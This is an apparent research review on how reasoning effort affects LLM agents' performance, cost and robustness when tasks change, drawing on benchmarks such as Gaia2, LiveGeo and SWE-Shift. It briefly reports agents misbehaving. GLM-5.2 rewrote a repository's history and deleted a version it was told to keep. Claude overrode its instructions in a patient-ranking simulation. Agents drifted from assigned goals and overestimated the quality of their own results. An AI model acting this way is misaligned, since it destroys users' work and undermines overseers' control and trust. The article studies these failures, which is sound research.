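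Reduced disclosure probably isn't the whole explanation. Gemini 2.5 Pro had by far the largest drops, yet its number of long replies hardly changed (0.42 per conversation without thinking and 0.34 with it, not a statistically significant difference). When the prompt asked for a written thought instead of a function call, Gemini's scores didn't change, so its drops seem to have more to do with the compulsory function call than with thinking. Across all seven models, the written-thought version raised seven scores, lowered five and left two unchanged. These results are too mixed to support the paper's claim that the harmful trend persists in that version.

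Li and colleagues also tried to remedy this by instructing agents to disclose as much information as possible. The instruction raised the average success rate on retail and airline tasks by 2.5 points for GPT-4o, 1.3 for Gemini 2.5 Pro and 2.9 for DeepSeek-V3.1. This suggests that telling users more helps agents in general. It doesn't show that the instruction repairs the damage done by thinking, because only agents that did not have to call the think function received it, but developers can easily try it.

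### Overthinking

Overthinking is reasoning that continues after it has stopped being useful. Agents are prone to overthinking questions that reasoning alone can't answer, because the facts they need are often outside the model. A single search or test may settle such a question.

Alejandro Cuadron and colleagues described this problem early in 2025 in *The Danger of Overthinking*. They used a language model to grade about 4,000 runs of software-repair agents on how far each agent relied on its own reasoning instead of feedback from its environment. Some agents planned at length and hardly acted. Others issued a series of actions without waiting for the first result, or gave up because they predicted failure without testing anything. Runs with more overthinking succeeded less often, but this is a correlation, and hard tasks could cause both overthinking and failure. Li and colleagues note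 that Junhong Shen and colleagues found a similar trade-off between thinking and interaction in web agents the same year.

Comparing the same model with thinking on and off gives better evidence. *CCTU* (2026) tested models on using tools under strict constraints. Most did better in slow mode, with thinking on, but Claude Opus 4.6 and Kimi K2.5 did not. In one task, Opus had to find information through a query with several parameters. In fast mode, it adjusted the parameters after the first query failed and found the answer. In slow mode, it changed several at once on every attempt and never found the right combination. In another task, a model had to find where a clash took place, and the question named two countries. In fast mode, the model tried one country and then the other. In slow mode, it tried to work out other possible locations and didn't use the two in the question.

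Thinking can also introduce false beliefs about what the agent has done. The same paper describes a run in which Seed-2.0-Pro received feedback to call certain tools in parallel. In its reasoning, the model wrongly treated one of them as already called, so it skipped that call and never got the information.

*How Foundational Skills Influence VLM-based Embodied Agents* (Peng, Bu and colleagues, 2026) tested agents that saw a simulated room through a camera and chose exact distances to move and angles to turn. With thinking on, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Opus 4 got better at describing the scene and planning household tasks, but worse at centering their view on a visible object and moving to within a meter of one. The planning test let agents get around by calling ready-made navigation functions, so a good plan didn't depend on precise steering. The researchers suggest that too much reasoning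 interferes with simple actions, but they didn't test this explanation, and the finding rests on two models from 2025.

Slow thinking has mixed effects on easy questions. *SyntaxBench* (Larni, Nahed and colleagues, 2026) tests models on questions about strings of letters, such as whether a string is a palindrome. With four worked examples in the prompt, Qwen3.6-27B scored 95.2% in fast mode and 88.6% in slow mode. It recognized 91% of the true palindromes in fast mode but 77% in slow mode. Without examples, however, slow mode raised its score from 91.9% to 95.5%. The questions were equally easy both times, so their ease alone can't explain the drop. For Gemma4-31B, thinking made almost no difference on the four tasks it had nearly mastered.

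Models can also waste a lot of reasoning on unanswerable questions. In *Missing Premise Exacerbates Overthinking* (2025), Chenrui Fan and colleagues removed a necessary fact from mathematics problems. Reasoning models wrote much longer answers to these problems than to complete ones. Models without reasoning training were more likely to point out that something was missing. As in other comparisons between different models, training could explain the difference.

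More checking doesn't necessarily prevent failures. Sun and colleagues found that agents check their work more at higher effort, whether they pass or fail the task. When asked to clean up a code repository, GLM-5.2 passed at lower effort. At maximum effort it did more checking, but it also rewrote the repository's history and removed a saved version that the task required it to keep.

### Why tokens per step can mislead

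A slow agent usually writes more at each step, but this alone doesn't reveal how much it writes in total, because

total output = number of steps × output tokens per step

and thinking can change both. An agent that thinks before acting may find the right action sooner and take fewer steps. Fewer steps also mean less input. Agents typically send the whole history back to the model at every step, so the total amount of input grows roughly with the square of the number of steps.

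Suppose a fast agent takes 20 steps and writes 100 tokens at each, while a slow one takes 8 steps and writes 250 at each. Both write 2,000 tokens in total. If each agent reads 500 tokens at the first step, 1,000 at the second and so on, the fast agent reads 105,000 tokens over the whole run and the slow agent reads 18,000.

Agents can use far more input tokens than output tokens. In the manufacturing study by Ajenifujah and colleagues, Claude Haiku 4.5 averaged 75,608 input tokens per task and only 1,583 output tokens. Sun and colleagues found that, in one case, turning reasoning off made an agent more expensive. On tasks it solved at every setting, GPT-5.6 Luna averaged 21.5 model calls with reasoning off and 5.4 at low effort, and the runs without reasoning cost 4.6 times as much.

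Higher effort can also increase the number of steps. On SWE-Bench Pro tasks that GPT-5.6 Sol solved at every setting, its average number of calls rose from 14.7 at low effort to 28.4 at xhigh. According to *How Do AI Agents Waste Your Money?* (2026), higher effort also increases the number of turns on SWE-bench Verified, another set of software repairs, but on the customer-service benchmark τ²-bench it makes each turn longer and leaves the number of turns nearly unchanged. A comparison of the two modes should include total tokens, the number of steps and the time taken.

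Comparing token use across different models can be even more misleading. In *CLASHarness* (2026), a benchmark of agents that operate computers, raising ten models from low to high effort improved five, left four about the same and made only one worse. Yet across those models, the ones that used more reasoning tokens tended to succeed less often (a correlation of −0.70). This negative correlation mostly reflects differences between the models, perhaps because weaker ones reason less efficiently.

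### When gains are large, absent or negative

The largest gains come on tasks that the model often fails at low effort, provided that it reasons more and takes more turns at higher effort. *CoworkerBench* (2026) tests agents as coworkers in an organization. From low to the highest effort, the success rate rose by 26.3 percentage points for Claude Opus 5.5 and by 13.5 for GPT-6.2 Astra. At higher effort, models used up to 56.9 times as many reasoning tokens per run and up to 3.8 times as many turns, and the models whose reasoning grew most also improved most.

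More reasoning can improve results substantially without using many more tokens. *ScrambleToolBench* (2026) gives agents tool-use tasks in series of five. In the version without changes, Gemini 3.1 Pro completed an average of 3.4 tasks per series at low effort and all five at high effort. Its token use stayed between 1,580 and 1,686 across the effort settings. More reasoning reduced the number of failed searches, which may have saved about as many tokens as the extra thinking used.

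Extended thinking doesn't help when the model already solves the task or doesn't use the thinking it is allowed, and it can also fail to help when it isn't directed at what makes the task hard. In *ToolSearcher* (2026), where agents have to find the right tools in a large collection, three general-purpose models did no better overall with thinking on. The researchers suspect that the extra reasoning added needless ideas to the search and drew it away from the functions the task required. *An Experimental Design Approach to Evaluating Agentic AI's Autonomous Model Discovery* (2026) found that when agents built statistical models on their own, higher effort improved only some measures of quality, and its clearest effect was on the resources they used. The agents often overestimated the quality of their results, and higher effort didn't reduce this.

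Thinking becomes harmful when it displaces something the task needs, such as steps for acting. In *CLASHarness*, the model that got worse was Gemini 3.5 Flash, whose success rate fell from 13.5% at low effort to 3.0% at high effort. It used up its steps in repetitive reasoning loops and reached the 20-step limit in 92% of its failed rounds. A looser limit might have reduced the loss, but real agents often work under limits too.

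Extended thinking can also make an agent explore less. *Measuring AI Agents as Teammates with Collaborative Intelligence* (2026) found that high effort raised the scores of five models by 2.7 to 5.7 points but lowered that of Kimi K3.1 Pro by 3.7. The clearest harm was on tasks where an agent has its own job to do, but the shared workspace also contains a problem that is nobody's responsibility. On 28 of these tasks whose basic job Kimi could do alone at either setting, it passed 52% of runs at its default effort and 27% at high effort. At high effort, it wrote 26% more tokens per run but made 54 tool calls instead of 89. It concentrated on its assigned job and read less of the workspace, so it was less likely to find the problem.

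## Does the slow mode cope better than the fast mode when conditions change?

In most tests, agents complete more changing tasks in slow mode than in fast mode. They usually complete more unchanging tasks too, so a higher score under change doesn't prove that slow mode makes them more robust. Few experiments have run the same models in both modes under change. The largest used Meta's Gaia2 benchmark. A smaller set of tests, in a simulated investment fund, covers changing goals.

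### How Gaia2 works

In *Gaia2*, Froger, Andrews and colleagues (2026) gave agents control of a simulated smartphone with 12 apps, including email, chat, a calendar and a cab app. Together, the apps provide 101 tools. The phone belongs to an invented person and holds at least 400,000 tokens of messages, contacts and other content, so the agent has to search for what it needs.

Events happen on the phone whether or not the agent does anything. Task writers can schedule an event for a fixed time or for some time after another event. The clock keeps running while the model thinks, so more may have happened by the time a slow agent acts.

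*ARE* (2025), which describes the software behind the benchmark, gives an example. A user wants the family's streaming password, so the agent asks the user's mother for it in a chat app. The user then tells the agent to forward the password to the father as soon as it arrives. The agent looks for the reply in the chat app, but the mother answers by email. An email notification appears before the agent's next step, and the agent has to stop searching the chats, open the email and forward the password.

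In Gaia2's main tests, agents received notifications of important events, such as new messages. The request can also prepare the agent for a change. For example, one sample task includes an instruction to update the calendar if a friend suggests a different property or time for a viewing. Gaia2 therefore seems to test mainly how agents respond to changes they are told about, and less whether they discover changes by checking.

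To grade a run, the software compares every action that alters the phone's contents with a list of required actions that a person wrote in advance. These actions must match the list in number and detail, come in a workable order and, where it matters, happen at the right time. Agents may read as much as they like. A language model judges free text, such as the wording of a message. On 450 runs that people graded by hand, the method's grades matched the human ones 98% of the time, compared with 72% for a language model judging alone. An agent that makes a mistake and then corrects it can fail even if the phone ends up in the right state. This may favor slow mode, because an agent that thinks before acting may have less to correct.

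### Similar retention at every effort level

Three groups of tasks matter most for this question. Execution tasks require a long series of actions, such as adding a year to the age of every contact aged 24 or younger. Adaptability tasks include an event that requires the agent to change its plan. Noise tasks reuse 160 of the benchmark's scenarios and add random tool failures, altered tools and irrelevant events such as spam.

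The table gives the percentage of attempts that succeeded, with standard errors. The last column, which Froger and colleagues don't report, divides the Adaptability score by the Execution score as a rough measure of retention.

| Model and mode | Execution | Adaptability | Noise | Adaptability ÷ Execution |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5, minimal effort | 31.9 ± 2.1 | 19.2 ± 1.8 | 13.1 ± 1.5 | 0.60 ± 0.07 |
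| GPT-5, low effort | 52.7 ± 2.3 | 30.2 ± 2.1 | 28.3 ± 2.1 | 0.57 ± 0.05 |
| GPT-5, high effort | 69.2 ± 2.1 | 40.4 ± 2.2 | 35.4 ± 2.2 | 0.58 ± 0.04 |
| Claude 4 Sonnet, fast | 57.9 ± 2.3 | 38.1 ± 2.2 | 27.7 ± 2.0 | 0.66 ± 0.05 |
| Claude 4 Sonnet, slow | 62.1 ± 2.2 | 42.1 ± 2.3 | 31.2 ± 2.1 | 0.68 ± 0.04 |
| Qwen3-235B, fast | 22.7 ± 1.9 | 8.1 ± 1.2 | 10.8 ± 1.4 | 0.36 ± 0.06 |
| Qwen3-235B, slow | 28.1 ± 2.1 | 16.2 ± 2.9 | 6.9 ± 2.0 | 0.58 ± 0.11 |

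GPT-5's Adaptability and Execution scores both more than doubled between minimal and high effort. The ratio of Adaptability to Execution stayed near 0.6, but the gap between them grew from 12.7 points to 28.8. High effort therefore looks worse than minimal effort when measured by the gap and about equal when measured by the ratio, though it completed far more tasks.

One way to interpret the steady ratio is to treat an Adaptability task as an ordinary task plus a change, both of which the agent must handle to succeed. If the ordinary part is about as hard as an Execution task, GPT-5 could do it 32% of the time at minimal effort and 69% at high effort. In those cases, it handled the change about 60% of the time at either setting. On this reading, extra thinking improved GPT-5's general ability but not its ability to handle changes.

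But the two groups contain different tasks, so the ratio isn't true retention. Adaptability tasks may be harder for reasons unrelated to the change, and thinking doesn't help equally with all tasks. From minimal to high effort, GPT-5's score tripled on tasks that involve searching the phone, from 26.2% to 79.6%. It rose 2.5-fold on ambiguous requests, 2.2-fold on Execution and 2.1-fold on Adaptability. If Adaptability tasks involve a lot of searching, GPT-5 may have improved at their ordinary part by more than the Execution scores suggest, which would mean it got worse at handling the change itself. Some of the loss could also come from delay, since GPT-5 at high effort failed every task in the group with deadlines.

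Claude 4 Sonnet's results are less informative. Thinking raised both scores by about four points, but chance alone could explain either gain, and the ratio hardly changed.

With thinking, Qwen's ratio rose from 0.36 to 0.58, which would be a large gain in robustness, but its Noise score fell from 10.8% to 6.9%. The ratio's increase could be chance, since its standard error is about 0.13, and so could the lower Noise score. The sizes of the published errors suggest that the thinking version attempted each Adaptability and Noise task only once, while most models had three attempts. If so, its Noise score represents 11 successes in 160 attempts. If this was Qwen3's separately trained Thinking version, training could also explain part of these changes.

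For GPT-5, the Noise scores are somewhat better evidence that the slow mode copes better. Its Noise score rose 2.7-fold from minimal to high effort, more than its Execution score did, and most of the increase came between minimal and low. Thinking may have helped it deal with unreliable tools. The proper baseline is its score on the same 160 scenarios without the noise, which the results don't include.

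The standard errors are probably too small. They match a simple formula that assumes every attempt is independent, but repeated attempts at the same task tend to have similar results. Comparing the two modes task by task would recover some precision.

### Newer models on the same tasks

These models all date from 2025. *OmnilingualGAIA2* (Caciolai, Huguet Cabot and colleagues, 2026) tested seven newer models on four of Gaia2's task groups. Claude Opus 4.7 scored 88.1% on Execution and 75.6% on Adaptability in English, an Adaptability-to-Execution ratio of 0.86. GPT-5.4 scored 81.2% and 58.8%, a ratio of 0.72. Gemma 4, a much smaller open model, scored 67.5% on Execution and 63.1% on Adaptability, a ratio of 0.93.

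These ratios aren't comparable with the earlier ones, because a task counted as solved if any of three attempts succeeded. That rule raises low scores more than high ones, which pushes the ratio toward 1. The main runs used thinking or the provider's default effort, so they don't compare the slow and fast modes. But they suggest that skill at ordinary tasks isn't enough to make an agent adaptable, because GPT-5.4 led Gemma by almost 14 points on Execution and had no lead on Adaptability.

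Caciolai and colleagues did vary effort in a smaller test, in which they translated the tasks and the phone's contents into ten languages. Translation lowered the models' average scores by 8.8 to 18.4 points, and the gap between English and the other languages remained "largely undiminished" at the highest effort tested. More thinking therefore seems to have done little to reduce the harm from translation, although translation isn't a mid-task change. For Claude, about a third of the gap came from faulty translations, which more thinking could not have fixed.

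### When the goal changes

Menon, Saebo and colleagues (2026), in *Inherited Goal Drift*, studied whether agents keep to the right goal during a long run. Most of their tests took place in a simulated investment fund. The agent's instructions told it either to maximize profit or to minimize emissions, and investments that served one goal worked against the other. The researchers measured how far the agent's holdings had strayed from its current goal:

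drift = 0.5 − 0.5 × (money in the right stocks − money in the wrong stocks) ÷ total budget

Drift runs from 0, when the agent is following the goal perfectly, to 1, when it has put everything into the wrong stocks. An agent with 80% of its budget in the right stocks and 20% in the wrong ones has a drift of 0.2.

Two of the models, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Claude Sonnet 4.5, ran both with and without thinking. They faced several kinds of test:

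- In the pressure test, the agent pursued profit for 30 steps while emails and news urged it to protect the environment.
- In the takeover test, it continued a run in which an older model, GPT-4o-mini, had already drifted from the goal.
- In the planned switch, the instructions said to minimize emissions until a threshold and then maximize profit. GPT-4o-mini handled the first phase and the ten steps after the switch, then the tested model took over.
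- In the goal reversal, the agent pursued profit for 15 steps. The researchers then rewrote its original instructions to require low emissions, without sending a message about it.
- In the conflict test, a user's message contradicted the goal in the original instructions, which was supposed to take priority.
- In a separate simulation, the agent had to rank emergency patients by whether they had insurance, under pressure to rank them by medical need.

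| Test | Gemini 2.5 Flash | Claude Sonnet 4.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Pressure, investment fund | Almost no drift in either mode | Almost no drift in either mode |
| Takeover | Thinking reduced drift but didn't remove it | Thinking reduced drift but didn't remove it |
| Planned switch, 16-step first phase | Thinking helped | No clear benefit |
| Goal reversal | Both modes switched | Only the thinking version switched reliably |
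| Conflicting instruction | No benefit | Thinking helped |
| Pressure, emergency patients | Only the fast version drifted | Only the thinking version drifted |

Thinking helped each model in three of the six tests, but only one test showed a benefit for both. The benefit also depended on the length of the first phase. The thinking version of Gemini consistently returned to zero drift after taking over when that phase lasted 16 steps, but not when it lasted 32.

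Agents that failed after a switch had often identified the new goal. They put new money into the right stocks but didn't sell the old ones, even though the instructions said to use the whole budget. They were evidently better at recognizing a new goal than at undoing work that they or another model had done for the old one.

The emergency results are hard to interpret because an agent that ranks patients by need is disobeying its instructions, but many people would say it is right to do so. Menon and colleagues note that models' own leanings could have affected these results. Claude may have departed from its instructions because its reasoning led it to reject them, not because it lost track of the goal.

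The fund tests used only ten runs per condition and the patient tests only five, so small differences mean little. The goal reversal is more convincing because the difference for Claude was large. The fast version consistently failed to adopt the new goal, while the thinking version usually adopted it. The strength of the takeover test is that both modes continued exactly the same unfinished run.

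### Benchmarks that leave the question open

Other benchmarks test adaptation but don't run the same model in both modes. In Liu, Qian and colleagues' *AdaPlanBench* (2026), agents plan household jobs without knowing all the constraints. An agent asked to remove wrinkles from a suit might suggest an iron and learn that there isn't one, then suggest another hot tool and learn that the user worries about high heat. Each answer rules out a plan that seemed reasonable, although the world itself doesn't change. In the main test, a job had about 20 hidden constraints on the available tools and 22 on the user's preferences.

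GPT-5 did best of ten models, with 67.75% of its final plans meeting every constraint and being good enough to work. Gemini 3 Flash scored 43%, above the larger Gemini 3.1 Pro at 35%. We can't tell from these differences between models what thinking contributes.

Liu and colleagues tested whether agents were forgetting constraints by repeating all the known ones at every turn. This typically raised the share of plans that met the constraints by 5 to 15 percentage points, but it raised full success by less than 3 points for three of the four models, so forgetting was only a small part of the problem. In another experiment, agents revised plans that met the constraints but were unlikely to work. Full success rose by around 10 points, but the revisions also broke constraints that the original plans had met. The share of plans that met the constraints fell by roughly 20 points for commercial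 models and 40 for open ones. Slow thinking could plausibly help an agent check a new plan against all the old constraints, but the experiment didn't test this.

In *From Task Solving to Robust Real-World Adaptation in LLM Agents*, Pezeshkpour and Hruschka (2026) had models play a grid puzzle in which they collect keys and leave through a door. The agent sees only nearby squares. Hazards can spread, the reliability of moves changes every 25 steps, and the game moves the agent to another square every 50 steps. After 100 steps, the agent's abilities also change, so its moves may fail more often.

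Four models with their default thinking won between 22% and 50% of games, depending on the model and the size of the grid. Qwen3-235B, with thinking off, won one game out of 150. The prompt also allowed it to output only an action, so it couldn't reason in its visible answer. It's unclear how much of this large gap is due to thinking, because Qwen3 was also a weaker model and the researchers didn't run it with thinking on. The games also provide little evidence about how models handle the change at step 100. The thinking models' successful games lasted 23 to 85 steps on average, so most of them probably ended before the change.

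Huang and colleagues tested agents that carry notes through a long series of tasks, and measured how much the agents do when a change arrives. Across 20 models, the average number of rounds of tool use rose from 10.7 per task to 12.7 at the first affected task, then fell to 11.2 by the fourth. More activity didn't always mean better record-keeping, since GPT-5.5 used more rounds when the change arrived but made fewer attempts to update its memory. These figures don't separate slow and fast modes, so they don't show whether a slow agent uses the extra rounds better or needs fewer of them.

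The idea that reasoning might destabilize an agent when conditions change predates most of these models. In *Reasoning Capabilities of Large Language Models on Dynamic Tasks*, Wong, Bäck and colleagues (2025) prompted open models to reflect on their mistakes or plan ahead in games. This sometimes improved performance greatly and sometimes caused large drops. Smaller models gained most on complex games, but long prompts could hurt them on simple games that required quick reactions. The study tested prompting techniques rather than trained reasoning, so its results are now mainly of historical interest.

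### Does thinking add robustness of its own?

The best evidence that the slow mode can cope better comes from the test that reversed Claude's goal. Claude followed the profit goal almost perfectly in both modes when the goal stayed the same, so general weakness at investing doesn't explain the fast mode's failure after the reversal. Gemini's results in the planned switch support the same conclusion. Rauno Arike and colleagues, who built the original investment simulation, found that agents drift mainly by imitating the pattern of earlier actions in their context. Writing out the current goal before acting could plausibly help an agent break that pattern. GPT-5's Noise scores suggest that thinking may also help with faulty tools.

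However, GPT-5's ratio stayed steady across three effort levels on a much larger set of tasks. If thinking generally made agents more adaptable, the ratio should have risen with effort. Claude 4 Sonnet's ratio didn't clearly rise either, and higher effort did little to close the gap between languages. The main exception on Gaia2 is Qwen, which has a higher ratio but a lower Noise score.

Thinking can also make an agent rely on what it already believes, which is dangerous when the facts may have changed. *Can Small Agents Collaborate to Beat a Single Large Language Model?* (2026) describes several such failures, though on unchanging tasks. In one, the thinking agent decided that an online document was inaccessible and gave up without trying to open it. In another, it searched for confirmation of a strong belief about part of the question, while the agent without thinking searched neutrally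 and found the answer at once. *CCTU* describes similar runs, in which Claude Opus 4.6 recovered from a failed query only with thinking off. These are selected cases, so they show how thinking can do harm but not how often it does.

The evidence doesn't support the claim that slow thinking generally adds robustness beyond its gain in accuracy. It is better supported that thinking can help an agent follow a new goal stated in its instructions when its earlier actions suggest a different goal, though this depends on the model and the length of the run.

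Gaia2 also can't rule out a moderate general effect. GPT-5's ratio was 0.02 lower at high effort than at minimal effort, but the 95% confidence interval for the difference runs from about −0.17 to +0.13. Gaia2 had 480 attempts in each condition. At GPT-5's success rates, a test would need roughly 2,300 independent attempts in each condition to have an 80% chance of detecting a rise in the ratio from 0.6 to 0.7.

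A developer who only wants more finished tasks doesn't need to wait for that test. Across the three Gaia2 models, the slow mode (the most thinking) scored higher than the fast mode (the least thinking) in five of the six Adaptability and Noise comparisons, though not all of those leads are statistically clear. The thinking versions of Claude and Qwen also took fewer steps and cost less per completed task.

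## Can more thinking make an agent notice a change?

Thinking most clearly helped an agent handle change when Menon and colleagues rewrote the goal in Claude's instructions. Claude read those instructions at every step, so the new goal was already in its context. Many other changes don't automatically appear in an agent's context. If a restaurant changes its hours, the context still contains the old ones until the agent opens the page again. Thinking can help the agent notice this kind of change only by leading it to check.

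### The steps from a change to a new plan

Suppose an agent has picked a restaurant for the Friday dinner, and the restaurant then posts an earlier closing time on its web page. Responding to this change takes several steps, and the agent can fail at any of them.

| Step | In the example | Corresponding failure |
|---|---|---|
| Look again | Reopen the page before booking | Missing an update that was available |
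| Recognize that something relevant differs | See that the closing time has moved and that this matters for dinner | Misjudging whether an event matters to the task |
| See what it invalidates | Realize that the 8 p.m. table is impossible but the 6 p.m. one is not | Applying an event to the wrong place, time or person |
| Revise the plan | Choose another time or restaurant | Keeping a plan after recognizing that it no longer works |
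| Keep what is still valid | Still book for six, within the budget | Breaking other requirements in the new plan |

The last column lists the five types of failure that Zhou and colleagues identify in runs on the changing tasks in LiveGeo, their benchmark of city and travel tasks.

A model reasons about the text in its context, so thinking can help directly with every step except the first. *When Nothing Announces the Change* (2026) applies the same logic to agents that keep memories from earlier jobs. If the outside world changes without notice, the agent's memories still agree with one another, so comparing them doesn't reveal the change. The agent can find out whether a memory still holds only by querying the live system. Queries use resources too, so the agent has to decide whether to trust the memory, check it or solve the problem from scratch.

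There is some evidence that thinking helps with the later steps. In *Computation, Not Memory* (2026), agents work with files that can switch between locked and unlocked during a task. Reasoning before an action helped a model more than an accurate table of the files' states did, apparently because the model also had to work out what a file's state meant for its next action. Old reasoning was less useful because a note written before a file switched still gave the previous state.

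### LiveGeo agents rarely look at what has changed

LiveGeo has 149 tasks that come in both a static and a changing version. In the changing version, the agent submits a first plan and moves the clock forward. It can then look things up again before submitting a final answer. Of the 309 events in these tasks, 188 change what the user or another participant wants. Others, for example, close a restaurant or delay traffic. In the normal version of the test, the agent learns of an event only if it opens the right app.

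Zhou and colleagues ran GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Gemini 3.7 Flash under four conditions.

| Condition | Mean success |
|---|---|
| Nothing changes | 21.9% |
| The agent receives every relevant update | 16.3% |
| The agent has to find the updates | 7.2% |
| The agent has to find them among unrelated events | 5.4% |

Success fell by 5.6 points when agents received the updates and by another 9.1 when they had to find them. Having to find the updates therefore accounts for about three-fifths of the combined loss, excluding the further loss from unrelated events. Compared with receiving the updates, having to find them reduced success by 75% for GPT-5.6 Sol, 70% for Claude Opus 5 and 38% for Gemini. Gemini made about three times as many queries per task as GPT-5.6 Sol (25.9 against 8.6).

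Models handled known changes less well than the averages suggest. When a model received the updates, it failed at least two-thirds of the tasks it solved in the static version. More than half of its successes with updates must therefore have come from tasks it failed in the static version. Some of this difference is probably luck, since the two versions were run separately, and their correct answers can also differ.

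All nine models in the full study made most of their queries early, with 72% to 95% coming in the first third of the simulated period, depending on the model. After a relevant event, only 20.6% of runs queried the information it had affected. Among runs that had looked up that information before the event, 69% looked it up again, so it seems that most runs had never looked it up. For instance, an agent that never opens the messaging app won't learn that the user now wants a different part of town.

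Agents saw on average fewer than 30% of the necessary events, no matter how many queries they made in total. Models that made a larger share of their queries late in the task tended to succeed more often, but a correlation across nine models isn't enough to conclude that late querying was the cause.

When agents had to find the changes, success fell by an average of only 4.8 points on route planning, but by 26.7 on tasks that depend on local conditions and customs. Zhou and colleagues suggest that agents notice traffic changes through the route searches they make anyway. If so, an agent doesn't have to suspect a change that its normal next action would reveal.

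The researchers also used two language models to identify the main cause of each failed run, and people reviewed the results. Failure to monitor changes accounted for 79.4% of the failures on changing tasks and was the most common cause for every model. However, each run received only one main cause, and an agent that never sees a change can't misinterpret it, so missed updates may hide weaknesses in the later steps.

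Those weaknesses do appear in the 14.1% of runs where agents saw every necessary event. Agents reported the events correctly in 76.7% of these runs but reached the right decision in only 43.1%. In 36.4%, they reported everything correctly and still decided wrongly. More thinking could most plausibly help in these cases, because the necessary updates were already in the context. But the tasks were hard even without changes, so some of the wrong decisions probably had little to do with the updates.

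The drop is harder to interpret because, to succeed on a changing task, an agent also has to quote each event's message word for word, which most static tasks don't require. The quoting requirement made little difference for Gemini 3.7 Flash, which reached the right final decision on 17.4% of tasks and succeeded on 14.1%. It may have mattered more for GPT-5.6 Sol, which was better at deciding than at quoting.

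LiveGeo doesn't compare slow and fast modes. Its clock pauses while a model thinks, so long thinking times didn't cause agents to miss these events.

### Coding agents lose most of their successes

Coding agents have a similar problem. In *SWE-Shift*, Huang and colleagues tested 17 of them by continuing the same saved run with and without a change. All 17 did much worse with the change. The table shows eight of them.

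| System | Success without the change | Success with the change | Paired Success Rate | Conditional retention |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 67.35% | 24.79% | 20.34% | 30.20% |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 62.01% | 18.33% | 16.88% | 26.02% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 53.76% | 16.09% | 14.78% | 26.54% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 46.22% | 12.56% | 11.30% | 23.94% |
| Kimi-K3 | 31.41% | 12.09% | 8.20% | 25.12% |
| DeepSeek V4-Pro | 29.37% | 10.29% | 8.83% | 29.15% |
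| Kimi-K2.6 | 20.50% | 7.97% | 7.10% | 34.63% |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 11.23% | 1.16% | 0.90% | 6.02% |

Better coding agents completed more of the changed tasks, but they didn't keep a noticeably larger share of their successes on the unchanged tasks. This share, called conditional retention, was between 21% and 35% for 15 of the 17 systems. Kimi-K2.6 had the highest, although it completed only a fifth of the unchanged tasks.

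No system had any paired success on two of the 12 families of change. In one, a tool's permissions, format or session rules change, so calls that used to work fail. In the other, the agent has a result that describes an earlier state of the code and needs to get a new one. Agents did far better when a user added code to the part of a file the agent had to edit. Kimi-K3 scored 63.5% on that family and Claude Fable 5.1 scored 60.8%. The agent was likely to come across such a change during its normal work, as with traffic in LiveGeo.

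The zeros are weaker evidence than they look. Huang and colleagues describe four cases from these two families in detail, and GPT-5.6 Sol failed all four even without the change, so it could not have achieved paired success on them. If those cases are typical, many of the zeros occurred because the tasks were too hard or too strictly graded even without the change.

Grading was also stricter after a change. Among other added requirements, an agent had to make a fresh observation between the change and its first edit, so it would fail if it happened to write the right code without looking. That is reasonable for a test of whether agents check for changes, but part of the drop may come from the added requirements.

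In individual cases, agents succeeded and failed at different steps. While GPT-5.6 Sol was working on adding a power function to the database software Druid, a maintainer replaced a simple lookup table with one protected by locks. The agent read the new code, added the function and kept the locks. In another case, a collaborator added a feature to the web framework Django. The agent used the feature at first but removed it while fixing the original problem. All 39 of the original tests passed despite the removal. In a third case, the agent regained access to current information about its task but edited the code without consulting that information.

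Huang and colleagues ran two further experiments on five of the systems. In the first, they added three kinds of help one after another: a notice that something had changed, an up-to-date view of the current state, and removal of the dialogue from before the change. Together, these raised the Paired Success Rate by 6.0 to 8.7 percentage points, to between 10.9% and 17.5%. Removing the old dialogue gave the largest single gain in four of the five systems. This step always came last, so it might have helped less without the up-to-date view. Still, the result suggests that earlier dialogue can keep an agent following an old plan even when the current facts are in its context.

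In the second experiment, the researchers varied how many tokens an agent could use after the saved point, from 500,000 to 16 million. Each doubling up to 4 million added between 0.8 and 2.7 points. Raising the limit from 4 million to 16 million added at most 0.3 points in total.

The experiment did not test whether more thinking helps. The budget counts all input and output, so an agent uses up much of it by rereading its own history at every step. The open models in the study could also write no more than 4,096 tokens in a single response. A larger budget gave these models room for more steps but did not let them think longer at each one.

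*SWE-Shift* tested the four proprietary systems only at xhigh effort, so it has no lower-effort runs to compare them with. Even at that setting, they lost between 70% and 76% of their successes when something changed. A lot of thinking was not enough to prevent large losses, though the systems might have lost more with less thinking.

### Changes without a message

*CostBench* (Liu, Qian, Su and colleagues, 2025) compared announced with unannounced disruptions. The agent has to complete a travel-planning task with the cheapest sequence of tools. Each tool has an invented price, and some tools combine the work of several others. In the announced disruptions, the agent receives a message that a tool is no longer available or that the user's preferences have changed. In the unannounced ones, the prices change or some of the combined tools disappear.

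Unannounced price changes lowered success rates the most. GPT-5 found the exact cheapest sequence in almost every shorter task when nothing changed, but its success rate fell by around 20 percentage points after a price change, and Gemini 2.5 Pro's fell by almost 40. Losing a tool lowered each model's rate by only about 5 to 10 points, even though it altered the best sequence more (by an average of 0.54 on a scale from 0 to 1, compared with 0.38 for a price change). The researchers conclude that unannounced changes are harder because the agent has to detect them before it can replan.

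This may well be right, but the comparison is confounded. The other unannounced disruption, the removal of combined tools, had small and inconsistent effects, perhaps because it left fewer sequences to compare. New prices also require more arithmetic, since the agent has to add up the cost of each remaining sequence again. According to the paper's formal description, the agent sees the current tools and prices at every step, so the new prices may have been in its context with nothing to draw attention to them. Thinking could help with a change like that, but the study didn't compare thinking modes.

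### Old routines can crowd out checking

An agent may also keep using a method after clear signs that the method has stopped working. In *Set-shifting Behavioral Test for Harnessed Agents*, Ye (2026) had agents handle 90 meeting-scheduling requests in a row. The agents had three groups of tools for finding a free time. All three groups did the same job, but only one worked at a time, and the working group changed without warning. The other tools returned a bare failure message, so an agent had evidence of the problem as soon as it used an old tool and only had to try another group.

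The first two columns of figures show how many requests agents completed after 40 turns when the group of tools that worked stayed the same and when it switched to one that had never worked before. The last two show how often agents failed to try any working tool after such a switch. Ye measured this with the usual instructions and with an added instruction to change groups as soon as a tool failed.

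| Model | Completed, no switch | Completed, switch to new group | No working tool tried, usual instructions | No working tool tried, added instruction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 98% | 87% | 18% | 0% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 94% | 66% | 36% | 0% |
| MiMo-V2.5 | 100% | 60% | 34% | 44% |
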